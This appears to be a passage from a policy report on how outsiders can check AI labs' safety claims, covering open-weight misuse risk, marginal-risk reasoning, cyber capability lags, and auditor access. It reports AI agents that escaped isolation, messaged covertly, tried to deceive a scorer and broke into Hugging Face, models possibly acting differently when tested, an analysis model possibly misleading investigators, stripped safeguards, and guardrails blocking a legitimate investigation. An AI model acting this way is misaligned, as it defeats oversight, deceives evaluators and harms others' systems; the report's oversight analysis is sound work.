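Outsiders can do much less to check the risk tests. Labs often test for dangerous knowledge on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, to learn what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Customers never get that version, so an outsider who tries to repeat the test will probably get a refusal. Labs also have a legitimate reason to keep some test questions secret, because a good set of questions about weapons could help an attacker.

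Safeguard measurements are somewhat easier to challenge, since anyone can try to get round a filter, but a published refusal rate is harder to interpret. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself argued in November that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model could refuse 99% of blunt requests on a list and still help someone who approached the subject gradually.

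The conclusion about thresholds depends most on the lab's word. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic says the model does not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does not consider the model to have met the threshold for faster research, though it calls this second assessment uncertain. Outsiders could test Mythos 5.2 on their own research tasks, but this wouldn't show them how much it speeds up work inside Anthropic. That depends on the company's private code, its experiments and what its staff would have achieved without the model.

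METR's review shows that outsiders can check such a claim if a lab lets them see the evidence. METR could calculate the factor of 1.97, but it had to leave some of the forecasts it had seen out of its report, so ordinary readers see less of the evidence than METR did.

Even a lab's honest results may be wrong. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Claude might change its behaviour when it detects a test. If Claude did this during the tests reported in a system card, another team repeating them exactly could get the same reassuring results.

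## Misuse risk from released weights

If a lab published its weights, outsiders could check many of the claims they now have to take on trust. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model would get it too. People who oppose releasing a capable model's weights usually reason like this:

1. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them.
2. People can remove the safeguards.
3. The model adds to what an attacker can already do.
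4. The added harm exceeds the benefit of release.

Hardly anyone disputes that released weights can't be recalled or that users can remove a model's safeguards. Most of the disagreement is about how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and whether the benefits of release outweigh that added risk.

### What a developer gives up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or fix the released copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy the files and run them on unmonitored private machines. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but anyone with the weights can often remove them easily. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search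 on Hugging Face for models without refusals returns more than 8,000 results.

Closed models' safeguards sometimes fail too, so the fair comparison is between open models with no reliable safeguards and closed models with imperfect ones. Hardware also limits misuse for a while, because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers, which many attackers would have to rent from a company that could monitor them. But in August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

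Released weights can't be recalled, but they may become less dangerous over time. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software will be less useful to attackers once developers have fixed those flaws. Knowledge of how to handle a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way.

### Marginal risk

Criminals and search engines existed before open-weight models, so the total harm people do with a model overstates what its release caused. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology. This is a difference between two expected harms:

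marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small firms' payroll systems. If 2% succeed and each theft takes \$50,000, the expected harm is 20 thefts and \$1 million a year. A lab is considering releasing a model that would raise the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%. The expected harm would rise to 36 thefts and \$1.8 million, so the marginal risk of the release is \$800,000 a year. Blaming the release for the whole \$1.8 million overstates its effect, while defending it on the grounds that payroll theft already happens ignores the increase.

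The firms can download the model too. If they used it to fix enough flaws to lower the success rate to 2.5%, there would be 30 thefts and the marginal risk would fall to \$500,000. At 1.5% there would be 18 thefts, fewer than before the release, and the marginal risk would be negative.

The harm a release causes also depends on what would have happened without it. If another lab was going to release an equally capable model five months later, and the firms used neither model, this release would account for five months of extra thefts, or about \$333,000, rather than \$800,000 every year.

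Measuring only marginal risk can hide a large total increase when many labs release models in turn. If ten labs each release a model that raises the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point over the previous one, each can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk, but together they have raised the rate from 2% to 3%. Someone therefore needs to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the best model already available for download.

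Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how much risk and how much defence would exist without open models, gathers evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people disagreed partly because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

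In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were more concerned with future models. They argued that some models likely to arrive soon might be so dangerous that developers shouldn't release the weights, at least not at first, and should look for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than people on either side tend to assume. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence about the models people were already arguing over. Seger and colleagues asked what a developer should do before that evidence arrives, since a release can't be reversed. The difference matters most for rare disasters. If a release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the marginal risk would be 100 expected deaths a year, but the record of incidents would probably look the same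 for centuries.

Open-weight models can now carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish, and governments have begun to measure how well they do it. The sort of model Seger and colleagues worried about arguably now exists, at least for hacking. The comparisons Kapoor and colleagues asked for are still uncommon. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The paper also warns that one comparison at release isn't enough, because people may later train the model further, and recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

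### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. Its July 2026 analysis focused on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

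AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about \$85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2, and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was worse at these attacks, but at that price an attacker, or a small firm testing its own network, can afford to try many times.

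Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better a few weeks later, when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it just before the planned release of its weights. In one of ten attempts, it completed the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts it well behind the best American models, which reached step 28.5 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. In 41 tests involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

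Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Estimates of how far it trails the leading models differ. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives an American government estimate of about four months and reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar set.

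In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index that Epoch compiles from hacking tests and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore not caught up with Mythos Preview by Epoch's measure, although it nearly had by Anthropic's.

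In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends a good deal on how one converts scores into time.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
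| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | hacking (GLM-5.3) | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates are for the same model, GLM-5.3, so the difference between them comes from the tests and the method. The table does not show that the gap is steadily closing or widening.

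### What the models add in practice

A model's high score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't show how much a person would gain from using the model. A beginner may ask the wrong questions, or understand the answer and then contaminate the sample.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either language models or only the internet. The tasks together stood in for a process that someone might use to produce a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

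The main outcome was whether participants completed the core of the process. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, such as growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

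The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. There were only nine successes in total, so a standard margin of error leaves room for the models to have raised the completion rate by about 6 points, which would nearly double it. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same answers.

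Models have improved since the trial. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the strongest closed models available by the end of that summer, score 147.3 and 150.0 on Epoch's index of general ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but a new trial with today's open-weight models would test something at least as capable. Repeating the trial would probably be the most useful single study of biological misuse.

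Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it tried to measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking.

Even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

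OpenAI's method is much better than testing the default model and reporting that it refuses, because an attacker wouldn't use the default model. It also supplies the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. But OpenAI had a conflict of interest, since it ran the tests and set the threshold for a model it wanted to release. Attackers will also be able to use better tools on the same weights than OpenAI had in August 2025. And if each release is justified on the grounds that another model is already about as good, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

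### Misuse on record

The public record of misuse in 2026 is thin compared with the test results. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax in January, described a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which spent 293 days studying thousands of open models running on computers reachable from the internet. They could read the system prompt for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harm, such as scams or the theft of personal data. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards.

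A prompt that could enable harm isn't proof of a crime, and nobody knows how the other three-quarters of the models were being used. Many of the surveyed models were versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so the survey provides little evidence about the newer models that worry governments most.

In June, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GuidePoint Security also published his caveat that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers have found in the wild aren't very good.

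Nathan Lambert, the Olmo researcher, argued in the autumn that the danger from released weights had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, yet there was little public sign of new harm more than a month after its weights were released. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. "Black October" followed a few weeks later, with a rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software and more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He doesn't trace the October events to open-weight models, and much of the rush may come from defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

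His original inference was weak even before October. GLM-5.3 was less capable than Mythos Preview by Epoch's measure, and it arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too. Still, he is right that some people predicted a disaster, and none of that size followed the release.

The record is also biased, because misuse of closed models is easier to discover. Anthropic revealed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News notes that Anthropic could reveal this partly because it runs the service and can see what customers type. If someone did the same with downloaded weights, there might be no record. A short list of known cases is therefore less reassuring about open-weight models than about closed ones.

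### What a few months are worth

The short lag supports arguments on both sides of the dispute. If an equally capable model will be free to download in about half a year, a lab that withholds its own weights delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that free models are already extremely useful for several kinds of cyberattack, though it acknowledges that the model it discusses was worse than the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws.

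The lag also means that any dangerous ability closed labs develop will soon be available without their safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after placing it at the "critical" level for hacking. If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Astra, people could download a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026, so the delay could be longer.

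The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile, but five months is enough time for defenders to do something useful.

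Users are protected from a software flaw only after the developer has written a fix and they have installed it. Until then, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about \$1,000 each. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

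The closed labs' own choices may affect how far open models lag behind theirs. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If it is true, selling access to a closed model helps others build an open one. A leading lab that published its weights would remove the lag, so releasing the best model in the world carries a larger marginal risk than releasing one six months behind it.

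### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since people can remove a released model's refusals, some researchers try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a large test of this approach. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the text, they flagged documents using a list of technical terms, then used a small language model to decide which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

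Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject, and the team saw no loss on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, but the filtered models were substantially resistant. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add after pretraining had generally failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as those safeguards in this comparison.

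Filtering failed in a different way, because the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when the team supplied it in the prompt. An attacker who has the right papers, or who connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the protection. Filtering protects best against someone who wouldn't know which papers to look for. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

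When a lab filters dangerous documents out of its training data as a safeguard, publishing the filtered corpus lets outsiders search it and check that those documents are gone. Otherwise, they have to trust that the filter worked. The lab still has good reason to withhold the removed documents, because an attacker would need them to undo the filter.

Filtering training data probably wouldn't work for hacking. A model learns to find flaws in programs partly by learning to understand programs, and few developers would remove code from the training data. Filtering also can't help with weights that are already public or with rivals' unfiltered models.

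### What defenders gain

Open-weight models proved useful to Hugging Face in July, when it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It first tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but their guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

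Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than their victims. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both can be right, since a company with many software engineers is much better placed to use a new defensive tool than a hospital running ten-year-old machines.

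People who run a model on their own computers don't have to send their data to its developer. That matters to a firm investigating a breach and to a clinic with patient records. Users can also keep the same version of the model for as long as they need it.

Open weights also let outsiders test the model without asking permission, and AISI says that some of its own safety research requires open weights. It is less clear whether openness makes models safer, a claim made in the companies' July letter, *Open Weights*. Dario Amodei disputed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". His doubt is reasonable when it comes to repairs. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, its developer can fix the only copy in use. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep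 using the old one.

Kapoor and colleagues list distributing decision-making power as a benefit of open weights. In the restricted release of Mythos Preview, by contrast, one company decided which organisations could use the best tool available to protect themselves. Open weights take that decision away from the developer. They don't spread power evenly, since users still have to pay for computers, but the low running costs that AISI measured suggest that quite small organisations could afford to use open-weight models.

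Whether these benefits outweigh the added harm depends on the field. In computer security, defenders can use the same skill as attackers, and a software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days. There is no comparably fast fix for a new virus, because a vaccine takes months at best. So even if releasing a model that is good at hacking is worth the risk, releasing one that is equally good at helping people make pathogens might be a terrible mistake. For a model like Olmo 3, which scores below other downloadable models on several tests, the marginal risk is probably close to zero in both fields.

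Some of the defenders' gains don't require releasing the weights. The developers of the closed models could have lifted the guardrails for Hugging Face if they had checked in advance who it was and what it needed. But Hugging Face would then have depended on another company's approval in the middle of an emergency.

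## Access for chosen outsiders in place of publication

Labs could also let vetted outsiders check their claims. The lab would keep its weights and training data private, a few of these outsiders would examine them under its supervision, and the public would read their findings. If this worked, people could learn what a model can do without attackers getting a copy of it.

### Four forms of access

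In the oldest form of access, a lab lets outsiders test a model before release, sometimes with some safeguards switched off. METR's *Updates* page lists such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months and can study models in training, read internal records and question staff. Anthropic has had embedded evaluators since October 2026, and OpenAI announced its first in November.

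Research access lets outsiders run their own experiments on a model's weights or examine its internal calculations, while the weights stay on the lab's machines. OpenAI has agreed to something like this with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside. A service that would let any qualified researcher submit an experiment and get back the results is still a proposal.

The last form is a search tool for private training data. An outsider could enter a phrase and learn whether the data contained it, perhaps with a short extract, but couldn't download the collection. Such tools exist for public collections like ROOTS, but for the leading closed models this too is a proposal. The nearest thing is OpenAI's promise to show "relevant training data" to Apollo Research, a safety-testing group, for a study of whether training encourages models to work against their developer.

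The table compares how well each form could answer the four questions about capabilities, if the lab cooperated fully.

| Form of access | What does the model do? | Why does it do it? | What could it do? | How well will it do a user's job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | yes | seldom | partly, if testers can get past the refusals | only if they test that job |
| Embedded evaluators | yes | partly | yes, for the abilities they study | only if they test that job |
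| Research access to weights | yes | partly, from the model's internals | yes, if they may train it further | only if they test that job |
| Search of training data | no | partly, from the data | no, but it can expose a misleading score | no |

Embedded evaluators can also study models that the lab hasn't released, which nobody could do by downloading its older ones.

### Checking a closed model for leaked test questions

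Contamination is a good case for private access because the useful result is a single number. Suppose a lab reports that its closed model got 400 of 500 questions right on a science test, or 80%. An auditor wants to know how many of the 500 questions were in the model's training data.

The auditor would need the model's answer to each question and all the text it was trained on, including post-training examples and text that other models wrote. They would have to run their own search, because a typical developer's filter misses reworded questions. They would also need records from the time of training, such as logs and digital fingerprints of the files, to show that the lab hadn't handed over a cleaned copy.

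Searching trillions of words by meaning takes a lot of computing power, so the auditor might search only a sample, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. But a random 1% sample has only about a 4% chance of including any copy of a question that occurs four times in the full text. The auditor should therefore search the full text for exact copies, which infini-gram shows is feasible, and use the sample to estimate how common reworded copies are.

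Suppose the search finds copies of 150 of the 500 questions, and the model answered 141 of those correctly (94%) and 259 of the other 350 (74%). The auditor could publish those figures, the search method, the share of the data it covered and the search's error rate on pairs that people had checked by hand. Nobody could reconstruct the training text or the lab's data mixture from this, so copyright, privacy and competition give the lab little reason to object.

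The 20-point gap might not all be due to memorisation, since questions that circulate widely may also be easier. To check, the auditor could give the whole test to a fully open model whose training data contained none of it. If that model also did much better on the 150 than on the rest, they were probably easier. Even the 74% might overstate the closed model's ability, because training on some questions can raise the score on similar ones.

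None of the agreements labs announced in autumn 2026 clearly includes this check. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI could therefore add the check to an existing agreement quite easily.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of private access is an investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the company's work. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to give three people access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt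 works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit for the outsiders and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine researchers and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

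OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them seemed instead to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way because of an unintended fault in the benchmark.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also read their records to see how they had got the codes, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have just submitted the codes.

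The investigation also found that the agents together reached some goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to try out an idea for the rest. An ordinary test would miss this, and someone with the weights could discover it only by running many copies together, which few outsiders could afford at that scale.

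OpenAI set much of the investigation's scope. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the scope.

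OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the published version notes it.

The outsiders couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outsiders also had to request data from OpenAI instead of retrieving it from the company's systems themselves. At first they got about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in.

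By the last visit they had a much broader set of records, and they tested whether it was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many records had small gaps. An auditor of training data could similarly check whether material known to have been in training appears in the files the lab hands over.

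The records contained far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. Sol made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and its analysis often favored the agent whose record it was reading. The team couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using another company's model as well would have been an obvious precaution, but it might have meant sending OpenAI's records to a competitor.

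A lab can also learn something by preparing for outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records and found three break-ins by its models. While assembling records for METR in August, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might have found the fourth anyway, but METR's request led it to look.

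### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

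The arrangement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

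Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's terms have improved a good deal. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5. As recently as 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report.

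METR's most revealing work so far came from a separate project, begun before the embedded scheme, in which it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on the company's combined benchmark index about 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Readers also learned that Anthropic had trained three more models between July and October without releasing them.

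Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping those causes from competitors.

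OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models might secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed.
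- Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that are only for internal use.
- Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

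Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise and that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

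Some employees may still hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

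### When the lab chooses its auditor

Critics object that when a lab chooses, pays or partly silences its auditor, the audit makes safety standards that are only for show more convincing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case against OpenAI's programme, noting that the company has the final say on much of what its assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public.

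An outside audit is stronger evidence of a lab's care if a careless lab would be unlikely to accept the same auditor on the same terms. A careless lab would readily hire a business partner to answer narrow questions and keep a veto over the result, but it would be much more reluctant to let six experts search its records freely and publish without permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR is therefore fairly good evidence of care, and OpenAI's November agreements are weaker evidence.

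The published results also count against the idea that these audits are only for show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagreed about whether the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR's testers found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. A Redwood employee also took part in the OpenAI exercise.

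Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted about \$400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to do the work. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but even an honest auditor will feel the same pressure if they need a lab's permission to return.

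Mandatory audits, as in Illinois SB 315, would ease that pressure because a lab couldn't respond to a harsh report by skipping the next year's audit. But a lab that chose its own auditor could still look for a more lenient one. Registering auditors, as in California AB 1405, makes it easier to identify them and hold them accountable, but wouldn't by itself give them access to labs. An effective law would probably need to require audits, register auditors, and specify what auditors may see and publish.

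Legal protection for independent researchers would help people whom no lab has chosen. A lab could not close their accounts or sue them for testing its products in good faith. They could publish evidence of dangerous or embarrassing behaviour without asking permission. But they would see only what customers see, so they couldn't search the training data or study an unreleased model.

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC, but it is much weaker than a law because it is voluntary and a company can choose its own partner. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Zvi notes that it did so without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-level access, and he fears that the company is retreating from that promise. If so, the accord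 has given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

Labs have a reason to limit how many outsiders they let in, because every outside team with deep access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a fault in a researcher's home-made dashboard exposed it to the internet, and attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes that nobody reached any sensitive data, although some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle. The risk of leaks supports strict security at a few well-funded auditors more than it supports letting the lab decide what they conclude.

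### What publication still adds

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data without needing anyone's approval and found half of a logic test in it. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't need an agreement with OpenAI to notice that every number in a test of GPT-4 was prime. In both cases, outsiders asked a question that the original team had missed, and anyone who doubted the answer could look at the same material.

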